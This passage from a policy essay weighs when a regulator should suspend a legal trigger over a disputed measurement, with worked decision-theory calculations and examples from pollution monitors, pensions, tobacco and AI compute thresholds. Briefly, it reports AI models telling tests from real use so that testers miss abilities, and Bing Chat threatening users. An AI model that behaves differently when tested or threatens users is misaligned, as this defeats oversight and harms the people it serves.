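EU law similarly requires the EU's measures to be proportionate, which means suitable, necessary and balanced. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this requirement to the tests that AI developers must run on their models. They argue that a suitable test must provide a minimum of information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in performance, be relevant to the risk and follow sound measurement practice. A test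 that every model already passes would provide little information, so a duty that depended on its score would be hard to defend.

Against this, rules often apply to people they fit badly. A driver who does 90 miles an hour on an empty road may endanger nobody, yet few people would call the fine arbitrary, because the limit works well across all drivers and the police cannot assess each one. That reasoning does not justify fining a driver who was doing 60 because the speed camera was faulty. The charge of arbitrariness is therefore much stronger against a wrong figure than against a correct figure that is a crude proxy. Lawmakers who choose a crude proxy usually know that it will give the wrong result in some cases. They may not foresee that its link to the target will weaken later, and whether that has happened is a question of fact.

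Fairness is another argument for suspending a trigger. People in the same position should be treated the same, and faulty measurement can prevent that. Without the EPA's correction, a county with a T640 monitor could fail the soot limit while a county with equally clean air and a filter sampler met it. This unfairness comes from the difference between the instruments. If every monitor read 20 percent high, the limit of 9 would work like a limit of 7.5 for everyone, which is stricter than the EPA intended but not unequal. A general pause also creates inequalities. Whoever crossed the threshold a month earlier still has to comply, and a county with dirty air gets the same relief as a clean one. The fairness argument therefore mainly supports setting aside readings that are out of line with the others, as the EPA did for the faulty monitor in Shelby County.

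Some consequences are also hard to undo. If a regulator shuts a factory over a false reading, the skilled workers may have moved away by the time anyone finds the mistake. If the regulator waits, it can still shut the factory next year. Supporters of suspension therefore argue that a regulator expecting better information should prefer the choice it can reverse.

This argument works only if the harm from waiting is also reversible. Lead does lasting damage to children's brains, so a family in Flint could not undo the effects of drinking the water for another year. The argument fits the British pension case better, because ministers could have paid an improvement late but would have struggled to withdraw one they had already granted. Even there, members had to trust that ministers would want to use their power to end the pause.

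A final argument for a pause is that it might save the rule itself. An automatic rule needs public support, and a plainly wrong result can erode it. But a pause can also erode support, as the pension unions' anger showed. *Rules vs. Discretion After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey 2003), a review of the economics of rules, explains that a government can build a reputation for reliable conduct only to the extent that the public can observe what it does. Anyone can see why an official would ignore a thermometer that reads 60°C in a snowstorm, but when only the agency's own experts can see the error, outsiders cannot tell a justified pause from a favor.

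### The case for letting the trigger run

Uncertainty alone cannot be enough to suspend a trigger. Every measurement is uncertain, so if uncertainty were enough, no trigger would ever take effect, and lawmakers who create one plainly intend it to.

People who ask for a pause will answer that they meant only serious uncertainty. That is fair, but they then need to say how much uncertainty is serious, preferably before the result comes in. Even readings from the filter samplers in the soot dispute scatter from day to day, and nobody wants to suspend the limit for that reason.

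A deeper argument comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explain why a government can do better by committing to a rule in advance, even if it means well and knows exactly what its policies will do. One of their examples is a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. Suppose, using invented numbers, that living there is worth $20 million to the people who would build houses, floods would do $80 million of damage to those houses, and levees to protect them would cost $50 million.

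Once the houses are there, a sensible government builds the levees, because they cost $50 million and prevent $80 million in damage. People foresee this and build the houses, since taxpayers will pay for the levees. The country ends up spending $50 million to protect something worth $20 million, a loss of $30 million. If the government could bind itself never to build levees, people would compare a gain of $20 million with damage of $80 million and live somewhere else. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the best plan beforehand is no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it out.

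Applied to triggers, the argument runs:

1. People decide how much care to take partly by what they expect to happen if they cross the threshold.
2. Once somebody has crossed it, sparing them often looks like the better choice.
3. So officials who are free to pause will often do so, people will come to expect it, and they will take less care.
4. So officials should not be free to pause.

For example, a water system that expects leniency has less reason to pay for corrosion control. A dispute about the lead samples then gives officials an excuse for leniency at a time when they want one.

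The argument depends on people changing their behavior in response to the rule. In Kydland and Prescott's model, choosing what looks best at each moment does no harm if expectations about later policy don't affect earlier choices, or if those choices don't affect society's welfare. The argument therefore gives little reason to object to the British pension pause, because scheme members could hardly change their life expectancy in response to a cost cap.

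But another reason for binding rules does cover the pension case. Stokey points out that misguided, greedy or short-sighted people sometimes hold office, and that rules that are hard to change offer some protection against them. In one of her models, power passes at random between a far-sighted government and a short-sighted one. If the short-sighted kind is likely enough, a simple rule can be better, because it restrains bad governments a good deal and changes what good ones do only a little. Stokey suspects that many of the biggest policy blunders come from incompetence or pressure from special interests rather than time inconsistency.

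She also gives a reason to accept a crude proxy. Building on work by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe, she considers a central bank that wants to keep inflation low and can promise either to limit the growth of the money supply or to hold an exchange rate. Money growth may be more tightly linked to inflation, but in the model the public can directly observe only the exchange rate. If the bank cannot bind itself, the exchange rate may be the better promise because the public would see any breach at once. Likewise, a crude figure that outsiders can check may bind officials better than an accurate one that only insiders understand. This weakens the claim that a trigger is only as good as the match between its number and its target.

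Time inconsistency is a reason to distrust pauses that officials invent once they have seen the result, but it doesn't rule out every pause. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can specify different responses to different circumstances, as long as it does so in advance. A trigger could include a clause that stops it whenever a monitor fails its calibration check, and an official who used that clause would be following the rule. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations", and suggested that new economic rules passed by Congress should take effect only after two years.

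### Manufactured doubt and missing data

By the early 1950s, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. *Fake News*, a history of disinformation, recounts that the heads of almost every major American cigarette company met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on December 14, 1953, and agreed to fight the evidence together through public relations. The public relations expert John W. Hill persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the companies set up a research committee in 1954 and funded work that amplified the skeptics.

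The companies' own papers later revealed the purpose. A memo from the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson contains the line "Doubt is our product." According to court papers that SourceWatch reproduces, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, told its president in 1972 that the industry had followed a "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years. He described it as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

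The delay was long, and Bommasani and colleagues write that the first federal regulation came only in 1966 and required a one-line warning on each pack that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. In 2006 a court found that they had broken the law against racketeering, and an appeal court upheld part of its findings, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*.

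Silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling stone dust, is a closer match for a disputed trigger than tobacco, because the tobacco companies were mostly holding off rules that did not exist yet. *Silicosis history* recounts that a 1930 conference in Johannesburg, influenced by industry physicians, narrowed the definition of the disease for which workers could claim compensation. The American silica industry later worked to shape both what counted as silicosis and how doctors measured it. An industry that can shape the definition and the measurement doesn't need to fight the rule itself, because fewer workers will meet the threshold.

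The argument from this history is that doubt alone should not be enough to suspend a trigger. Regulated parties who would bear the trigger's consequence gain from every month of delay, and raising doubts often costs them less than complying, so they will raise doubts if that is enough to win a pause. *Doubt Is Their Product*, Gilbert's (2009) review of David Michaels' book of that name, describes how businesses press officials to explore every uncertainty before they decide anything. Since scientists can always ask another question, officials who agree to this may never decide.

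But a bad motive does not make a complaint false. The T640 monitors did read high, whatever the manufacturers stood to gain by complaining. Bommasani and colleagues, who draw a lesson for AI policy from the tobacco story, say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives. The history of cigarettes cannot establish whether the doubt in a particular dispute is sincere, but it does show why an official should ask for more than doubt before suspending a trigger.

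Doubt also lasts longer when the regulated party holds the data. *The Devil they Knew* uses once-secret documents from DuPont and 3M, the largest makers of the long-lasting chemicals called PFAS, to show how the industry delayed public awareness of the harm and so delayed regulation. AI developers have a similar advantage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research with guidance from more than 100 experts, points out that developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves.

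A party that expects the trigger to be suspended whenever evidence is missing may prefer not to collect that evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that lawyers already advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents can surface in a lawsuit.

Companies can answer that they have good reasons for secrecy, and Bengio and colleagues accept several, including intellectual property and model security. Those are reasons to keep data from the public and competitors, but a company can still show it to a regulator in confidence. When the government controls the figures, as the Treasury did in the pension case, the same argument counts against a pause that the government wants.

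### Burden of proof and precaution

If the true value is above the threshold, a pause allows harm to people, such as those who drink the water in the meantime. Officials may see a pause as a neutral way to wait for more information, but harm that they allow matters as well as harm that they cause. A pause therefore needs as good a justification as the consequence it delays.

Some people disagree because they think a government does a worse wrong when it imposes an undeserved burden than when it fails to prevent a harm. Even they have reason to hesitate before suspending a trigger, because the law has already settled what happens when the number crosses the line. Letting the trigger run is the default, and an official who pauses it is intervening. How many people a delay would hurt, and how badly, depends on the facts, and some delays would hurt nobody.

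People use "burden of proof" to mean either who must produce the evidence, and so loses if nobody does, or how strong the evidence has to be, which lawyers call the standard of proof. Suppose the evidence makes it 60 percent likely that a river is over its pollution limit. On that same evidence, the factory upstream avoids a cleanup if the agency must show that a breach is 95 percent likely, but has to clean up if it must itself show that compliance is 95 percent likely.

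Both choices involve values as well as science. *Stop, You're Killing us!*, a commentary on public health policy, calls the usual 95 percent confidence level entirely arbitrary and notes that small samples can make that level hard to reach even when the harm is real. It quotes the economist Talbot Page, who described demands for this kind of proof as waiting for "dead bodies" before acting. It argues that choosing a cautious standard of evidence always involves values, because someone must decide which mistake to be cautious about.

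People often appeal to the precautionary principle at this point, but they do not all mean the same thing by it:

- Acting on suggestive evidence. *Community-Initiated Breast Cancer and Environment Studies and the Precautionary Principle* describes a call for preventive action when the evidence of a risk is uncertain but suggestive, especially if safer alternatives exist. This lowers the standard of proof. Doubts about a lead reading would not be a reason to stop warning residents.
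- Moving the burden. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, which the breast cancer paper summarizes, makes those who create a risk responsible for studying and preventing it. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes a more demanding form, in which the promoters of a technology must show that its benefits justify its spread. On either version, a company that wants a pause would have to supply the evidence for one.
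- Acting above a set probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses a version that requires steps to prevent suffering once the probability that an AI system is sentient passes a certain level. It covers only measures that cost relatively little, so it would not support an expensive consequence.

The probability version is hard to apply when people dispute the probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* observes that if we cannot tell which side of the threshold a system falls on, we cannot be confident in applying the principle. Using this version to settle a disputed trigger may therefore create a second disputed trigger.

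Precaution can also support either side when the action a trigger requires is itself harmful. Suppose a nursing home must evacuate when a river gauge passes 4 meters. The gauge reads 4.1, but the staff suspect it is broken. A flood could drown residents who stay, but moving frail people at night could kill some of them. Both dangers are serious and uncertain, so a principle that calls for preventive action under uncertainty supports both evacuating and staying. The staff have to compare how likely and how bad the two outcomes are. The Wingspread Statement's advice to consider alternatives is more useful here, since the staff may be able to move everyone upstairs.

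### The debate over evidence in AI policy

In AI policy, people mostly argue about evidence before a rule exists, but the arguments are much the same. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Their report takes no position on which policies to adopt.

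It does give reasons to doubt that waiting will settle matters. AI models have become better at telling a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability. Major laws usually take years to pass, and the systems they cover change in the meantime. Someone who pauses a pension valuation for a court ruling can expect an answer, but evidence about AI may describe last year's models by the time it is settled.

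Nearly everyone in this debate claims to favor evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that two US administrations with sharply different views of regulation both made evidence the foundation of policymaking. Policymakers still have to decide whose evidence to believe. The study examines public comments on federal AI policy and distinguishes "issue advocates", whose evidence narrows the choices to the policy they want, from "honest brokers", whose evidence covers a range of views and widens the choices.

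Some people want stronger evidence before governments commit to a policy. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must be based on empirical evidence and science. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published that year by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, called for a high standard of evidence on risks before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of how likely highly advanced AI is to cause disaster are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them.

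The case is good because a far-reaching policy does a lot of damage if it is wrong, and a forecast without a track record is a weak reason to risk that. The camp does not ask governments to wait for a catastrophe. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, which counts simulations and historical comparisons as evidence and notes that people can predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. Bommasani (2025), *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, concedes that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, but argues for pursuing them harder, with NeurIPS, the largest meeting of AI researchers, organizing the search for consensus.

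Casper and colleagues reply that demanding strong evidence before acting can prevent that evidence from being produced. Companies hold much of the information policymakers want. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft patched it without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to study in a laboratory. A good safety record can mislead too, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it broke apart during launch in 1986.

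They also complain that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI companies. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't refute the article, just as the manufacturers' interests don't refute their complaint about air monitors.

Their reply distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing certain models. Process rules set procedures developers must follow, such as registering a model or reporting incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. If a crude threshold makes the wrong company register a model, the result is some unnecessary paperwork for that company.

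The two camps disagree less on this point than they seem to, since a duty to register is hardly a "highly committal" policy. How committal a policy is also matters for suspending its trigger, because a disputed number is a much weaker reason to pause a duty to report than to pause a ban, especially if the reports would help settle the dispute.

Much then depends on whether process rules are a light burden. Casper and colleagues argue that the leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on their list, such as risk assessments. They also expect the objection that information will lead to stricter rules later, and answer that it will do so only if people find it persuasive. But the burden varies more than the example of registration suggests. Mougan and colleagues note that a thorough test can take a lot of computing power and staff time, require access to sensitive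 parts of a model, or interrupt its use.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests, and compare three ways to test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval shows the model which code contains the flaw. A model that fails despite this help probably poses little risk of this kind, but a pass is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is more realistic and costs more to run, and CyberGym, which covers far more flaws, appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could require the cheap test first, add the others only if warning signs appear, and continue until it is confident enough in its estimate of the risk. Mougan and colleagues see this as a way to reconcile proportionality with precaution, which are both binding principles in EU law. They add that balancing information against burden takes a value judgment as well as science.

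## Calculating whether to act on a disputed figure or wait

People who argue over a pause usually disagree about how likely the figure is to be wrong, how bad each mistake would be, or both. A short calculation combining the two shows which disagreements affect the decision and how long a pause can last before it does more harm than it prevents.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the true value is over the threshold. Let C be the harm of a false alarm and H the harm of a miss, both measured over the same period, such as the length of the requested pause.

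Letting the trigger act is a mistake only if the true value is below the threshold. The probability of that is 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)C. Pausing is a mistake only if the true value is above the threshold, so its expected cost is pH. Acting is better when

$$pH > (1-p)C.$$

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + H) > C, and so

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

If a false alarm does harm C and a miss does nine times as much, the break-even probability is C/(C + 9C) = 0.1, so the official should act whenever the chance that the true value is over the threshold exceeds 10 percent. Most alarms at that probability will be false, and the official has to be willing to defend them. The break-even probability rises to 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and to 0.9 if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss.

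Doctors have a version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) credit it to Pauker and Kassirer in *The threshold model revisited*. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. The same reasoning works in a criminal court. Günther (2026) calculates in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* that if a wrongful murder conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a judge should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

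H is easy to get wrong, because it is a net figure: the harm that the trigger's consequence would have prevented, minus what the consequence would have cost. Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, imagines an anti-nausea drug that may cause birth defects. The drug brings $300 million of relief, and if it is dangerous it does $1 billion of harm. Wrongly taking it off the market costs $300 million. Wrongly leaving it there costs only $700 million, because the patients still get their relief. The break-even probability is

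$$\frac{300}{300+700} = 0.3.$$

Anyone who put the full $1 billion in for H would get 0.23 and ban drugs too readily.

Another mistake is to count the same doubt twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors against this, since the formula works only if the probability and the harms are independent. For a trigger, H should be the harm if the true value is over the threshold. An official who has already lowered H because the reading might be wrong should not then multiply it by p.

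Page also argues that losses in later cases count, because companies will look at this decision when they make their own next decisions. If a pause leads others to take less care, as Kydland and Prescott's argument implies it can, the resulting harm belongs in H.

### From a measurement to a probability

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) gives the standard way to calculate p from a measurement. It reproduces a guide known as JCGM 106 and is published by OIML, the international organization for legal metrology, which covers the measurements that laws and trade depend on.

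The guide represents what the measurer knows about the true value as a probability curve, often the bell-shaped normal curve. The curve centers on the measured value, y. Its standard deviation, u, is the "standard uncertainty" of the measurement. About 68 percent of the probability lies within one u of the measured value, and about 95 percent within two. To find p, divide the distance from the measured value to the threshold, T, by the standard uncertainty:

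$$z = \frac{T-y}{u}.$$

The next step is to look up how much of the curve lies beyond that point, which is 20 percent when z is 0.84, 10 percent when it is 1.28, 5 percent when it is 1.64 and 1 percent when it is 2.33.

The break-even rule amounts to a guard band below the threshold. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the official should act once p, the probability that the true value exceeds the threshold, passes 0.1. This happens when the measured value comes within 1.28 standard uncertainties of the threshold from below.

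A guard band can also lie on the other side of the threshold. In an example from OIML, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 percent on a road with a limit of 100 km/h, and want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding before they write a ticket. For that level of certainty z has to be 3.09, so they should ticket only drivers whose measured speed is at least

$$\frac{100}{1-0.02\times 3.09} \approx 107 \text{ km/h}.$$

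By the break-even rule, this policy makes sense only if a wrongful ticket is 999 times as bad as letting a speeder go. The police may have good reasons for thinking so, but few of them will have expressed it as a ratio.

Many triggers have no guard band. An official who acts whenever the measured value is over the threshold is acting whenever p is above 0.5, which is right if the two mistakes are equally bad. It may also be right if lawmakers were especially worried about misses and set a low threshold for that reason, because an official who added a guard band would then be allowing for the same worry twice.

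Guard bands also cause inspectors to reject good items. OIML describes a factory whose machine makes 10 bad resistors in every 100. Inspectors who test all 100 with a narrow guard band reject 16, of which 7 are good, and ship 84, of which 1 is bad. A wider band would catch more bad resistors but also reject more good ones. Only a better meter (or a better machine) reduces both mistakes. In another of the guide's examples, a meter five times as precise cuts wrongful rejections from about 1.5 percent to 0.07 percent and wrongful acceptances from 0.1 percent to 0.04 percent.

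All of this assumes that the quantity has essentially one true value and that the figure already includes a correction for any known bias. For example, a reading from a T640 monitor needs to be corrected before p is calculated.

### An estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a regulator has imposed duties on an AI developer because an early estimate put its model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold of 10^25. The developer recounts, gets 8 × 10^24 and asks the regulator to suspend the duties until an auditor has checked its logs. The regulator accepts the new figure as the best available. The developer describes it as accurate "within 30 percent", the margin the European Commission (2025) allows, but doesn't say how often the true value should fall within that margin.

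Thirty percent of the estimate is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer means that the true value will be inside the margin 95 percent of the time, the margin is about two standard uncertainties wide on each side (1.96, to be exact), and

$$u = \frac{2.4 \times 10^{24}}{1.96} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24}, \qquad z = \frac{(10-8)\times 10^{24}}{1.2 \times 10^{24}} \approx 1.6.$$

That makes p about 0.05. But engineers often quote a margin of one standard deviation. In that case u is the full 2.4 × 10^24, z is 0.83, and p is about 0.20.

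| Meaning of "30 percent" | Standard uncertainty | p | Acting is better if H is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent bound | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.05 | 19 times C |
| One standard deviation | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.20 | 4 times C |

When H is nine times C, the regulator should grant the pause on the 95 percent reading and refuse it on the other, even though the estimate is 8 × 10^24 in both cases. Using the guard band leads to the same decisions, because the developer's figure falls between the two levels above which the regulator should act, about 8.4 × 10^24 on the 95 percent reading and about 7.2 × 10^24 on the other.

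A third reading is that 30 percent is an outer limit and every value within it is equally likely. The true value then lies between 5.6 and 10.4 × 10^24. That range is 4.8 × 10^24 wide, and 0.4 × 10^24 of it is over the threshold, so p is about 0.08.

The regulator can ask the developer which of these it meant. That should take a day or two and doesn't require suspending anything.

### What waiting can buy

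So far the regulator has had to decide on today's evidence. But people usually ask for a pause because they expect better evidence soon, and here the auditor is due to report in three months.

Take p as 0.20 and add some invented costs. The duty is to run a security program that costs $1 million a month. If the model really is over the threshold, going without the program does a net $9 million of harm a month. A three-month pause then has an expected cost of

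$$0.20 \times 3 \times 9 = \$5.4 \text{ million},$$

while keeping the duty in force has an expected cost of

$$0.80 \times 3 \times 1 = \$2.4 \text{ million}.$$

The regulator should keep the duty in force and lift it if the auditor finds that the model was under the threshold. The regulator will get the coming report either way, so the report is not a reason to pause the duty if the regulator can change course later without added burden.

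The report also has to be able to change the decision. If it could lower p from 0.20 to 0.12 at most, the regulator would keep the duty in force with or without it, so the report would have no value for this decision.

Waiting for information becomes valuable when acting now would destroy or spend something that nobody can get back. Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this point about developing wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dam worth $10 million would flood a valley that is equally likely to be worth nothing or $16 million. Building now gains $10 million and loses $8 million on average, for an expected gain of $2 million. If a survey next year will reveal the valley's value, the government can wait and build only if the valley is worth nothing. Waiting then gives it an even chance of gaining $10 million,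 for an expected gain of $5 million if the year's delay costs little. That is $3 million more than it would expect to gain by building now.

Economists call the extra $3 million quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that in an all-or-nothing choice this value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole, so there is no value in keeping the option open to wait for worthless information.

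Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made option value central to the study of business investment in a 1994 book. A company that could never recover the price of a factory may do better to wait, even if the factory looks profitable on average. This resembles the case of the valley, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two ideas are related.

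### A three-month pause and an open-ended one

Complying with a trigger can involve an investment of this kind. Suppose that the security program also needs a $10 million facility with no other use. If the model is over the threshold, the developer will have to build the facility sooner or later, and a pause saves nothing. If the model is under the threshold, acting now wastes the $10 million. For a pause of m months, the expected costs in millions of dollars are

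$$\text{pausing: } 0.20 \times 9m = 1.8m, \qquad \text{acting now: } 0.80 \times (10+m) = 8 + 0.8m.$$

If the dispute has a 4 percent chance of ending in any given month, an open-ended pause would last 25 months on average.

| Length of the pause | Expected cost of pausing | Expected cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $5.4 million | $10.4 million |
| 8 months | $14.4 million | $14.4 million |
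| Open-ended (25 months on average) | $45 million | $28 million |

The three-month pause is now a good idea, but the same figures make the open-ended one a bad idea. The saving on the facility is made only once, while the harm from a miss grows every month and exceeds the saving after eight months.

The first row assumes that the auditor is certain to settle the matter. Suppose that there is only a probability q of that, and that the regulator will impose the duty after three months regardless. The pause then avoids wasting the $10 million only if the audit succeeds, and it is worthwhile when

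$$0.80 \times (10q + 3) > 5.4,$$

which means when q is above 3/8. A regulator who would extend the pause each time the audit ran late has in effect chosen the bottom row of the table. The British pension pause had no end date when it began, and it lasted about eighteen months.

If p is 0.05 instead, pausing is cheaper than acting, however long the pause lasts. Pausing costs an expected $0.45 million a month, compared with $0.95 million for acting, and may also save the facility. On that reading of "30 percent", the regulator would never have a reason to end the pause, so it is even more important to ask the developer what the margin means.

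Some harm is also irreversible, which is a reason to act sooner. In the pollution model of *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing*, unrecoverable policy costs are a reason to act later and do less, while permanent environmental damage is a reason to act sooner and do more. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) likewise finds that the chance of irreversible climate change adds an option value to early action, while irreversible investment in cutting emissions counts against acting early.

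For an AI model, theft could be the permanent harm, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. Suppose that, without the security program, there is a one in ten chance of theft during the three months, and that a stolen copy of a model over the threshold would do $500 million of lasting damage. This adds $50 million to the harm of a miss. The three-month pause now has an expected cost of

$$0.20 \times (27 + 50) = \$15.4 \text{ million},$$

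against $10.4 million for acting, and the regulator should refuse it. Pausing and acting would cost the same if the risk of theft added $25 million to the harm of a miss instead of $50 million. A developer who mentions only the facility, or a critic who mentions only the theft, is leaving out a number that could reverse the answer.

### When people dispute the inputs

The arithmetic is easy, and someone who dislikes the answer will usually go after p or H instead.

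Page considers what a court should do when one side puts the probability that a drug is harmful at 0.8 and the drug's maker puts it at 0.2. If the court finds the maker's case slightly stronger, Page argues, it should still form its own estimate, perhaps 0.45. Adopting 0.2 would treat the maker as entirely right when the court thinks the two sides are nearly level. The court should then compare its estimate with the break-even probability, which is 0.3 in Page's example. Because 0.45 is higher, the maker loses even though the court found its evidence slightly more convincing.

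The two readings of "30 percent" can produce the same surprise. Suppose that the developer cannot say what it meant, and the regulator thinks it 60 percent likely that the margin was a 95 percent bound. Then

$$p = 0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.11.$$

With H at nine times C and no facility to build, the regulator should act, even though the reading that favors a pause is more likely. An official who considered only the more likely reading would wrongly pause.

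Page's method calls for the official to form their own judgment after hearing both sides. Averaging the parties' numbers would be a mistake because either party could move the result by exaggerating.

In some disputes there is no p to estimate, because the parties disagree about what to count. The developer might get 8 × 10^24 by leaving out the computation that produced its training data, while the regulator gets 1.2 × 10^25 by including it, and both may have counted correctly. The official can run the calculation under each definition to see whether the choice matters, but if it does, someone with authority has to choose the definition. Other figures, perhaps including estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, are so uncertain that p could have almost any value.

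H is hard to set when the harm is to lives or rights, or is an unprecedented catastrophe, and the parties share no scale for comparing it with compliance costs. Suppose a critic says that a miss could be 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The break-even probability is then about 0.0001. If one standard deviation is 30 percent, the regulator would have to act on any estimate above about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the legal threshold. The critic may be right about the danger, but the remedy would be a lower threshold, which should not be set in a dispute over one reading.

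Probabilities this small are also unreliable because they come from the far edge of the curve, where its exact shape matters most. When a laboratory estimates its uncertainty from only ten test samples, OIML uses a curve with fatter tails than the normal curve. To be 95 percent sure, the laboratory needs a margin of 1.83 standard deviations instead of 1.64, and the gap widens quickly at higher levels of certainty.

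Even so, a rough range for p can be enough to decide. Suppose everyone accepts that p is between 0.05 and 0.20, and leave out the facility and the theft. If H is more than 19 times C, the regulator should act for any p in that range. If H is less than 4 times C, the regulator should pause. The regulator needs a more precise estimate of p only if H is between 4 and 19 times C.

The calculation can also start from p and give the ratio of harms above which the regulator should act. Suppose the developer thinks a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm and its critic thinks 100 times. If p is 0.20, the ratio only has to exceed 4, so both should want the regulator to act, and their disagreement about H need not delay the decision. If p is 0.05, the ratio has to exceed 19, which lies between their figures, so the disagreement matters. A better count might still settle it. If the developer could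 reduce its standard uncertainty to 10 percent of the estimate, p would fall to about 0.006. Acting would then make sense only if a miss were at least 160 times as bad as a false alarm, so even by the critic's figure the regulator should grant the pause.

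## Who may suspend a trigger, and what they must show

An official may conclude that a pause is the better choice and still have no power to order one. The trigger is part of the law, so an agency that ignores it because the figure looks doubtful breaks the law, however good its reasons. A lawful pause can come from a power written into the rule, a new act of the legislature, or a court order suspending the consequence until the case is decided.

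### A power in the rule, or a new law

The quickest way to suspend a trigger is to use a power that lawmakers provided in advance. The Treasury paused the British pension mechanism under its existing power to issue Directions, and the EU's AI Act has its own procedure for contesting a classification. The wording of the power determines what the official must show. The US Clean Air Act lets the EPA suspend a rule for up to three months while it reconsiders an objection, but only if the objection is central to the rule and nobody could practicably have raised it during the comment period. In 2017 the EPA used this power to suspend limits on methane leaks from oil and gas sites. A federal appeals court overturned the suspension because the industry could have raised its objections in time. A condition like this stops people from withholding an objection until they need a delay.

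An agency has the instruments and staff to judge a measurement, but it may also have a stake in the outcome, as the Treasury did.

A legislature can suspend a trigger or change what it counts without proving anything about the measurement. In December 2010, during a long slump, Congress temporarily let states use a three-year comparison instead of a two-year one in the Extended Benefits trigger, which kept benefits going without suspending the trigger. But legislatures are slow, so legislation is better suited to disputes over what to count or where to set the threshold than to doubts about last month's reading.

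American agencies without a specific power to suspend a trigger sometimes turn to section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act. Section 705 lets an agency postpone the effective date of its own action during a court challenge if it "finds that justice so requires". In 2017 a federal court in California ruled twice that the Interior Department could not use section 705 to shelve rules that had already taken effect, so the section is little help with a trigger that has been law for years. An agency might still argue that each new action under the trigger, such as designating a county as failing the soot limit, has its own effective date.

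### What judges ask before they suspend anything

In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a man from Cameroon asked American judges to stop his deportation while he appealed. The US Supreme Court said that a judge deciding whether to grant a stay, an order that puts a decision on hold, should consider four questions:

1. Has the applicant made a strong showing that they are likely to win?
2. Will the applicant suffer irreparable harm without a stay?
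3. Will a stay substantially injure the other parties?
4. Where does the public interest lie?

Of the four factors courts weigh when deciding whether to grant a stay, the two most important are whether the applicant is likely to win the case and whether the applicant will suffer irreparable harm without a stay. A mere possibility of either is not enough. The other two factors, harm to other parties and the public interest, merge when the government is the opponent. Section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act also lets courts postpone an agency's action as far as necessary "to prevent irreparable injury", and judges generally apply the same four factors.

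On the first question, the judge has to predict whether the agency broke the law. Someone who disputes a measurement may find this hard to show, because American courts give agencies a lot of room on technical matters. A company that says a monitor reads 6 percent high will usually have to show that the agency ignored evidence or failed to explain itself. A dispute over what to count can have a better chance if it depends on the wording of a statute, because judges have decided for themselves what statutes mean since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024).

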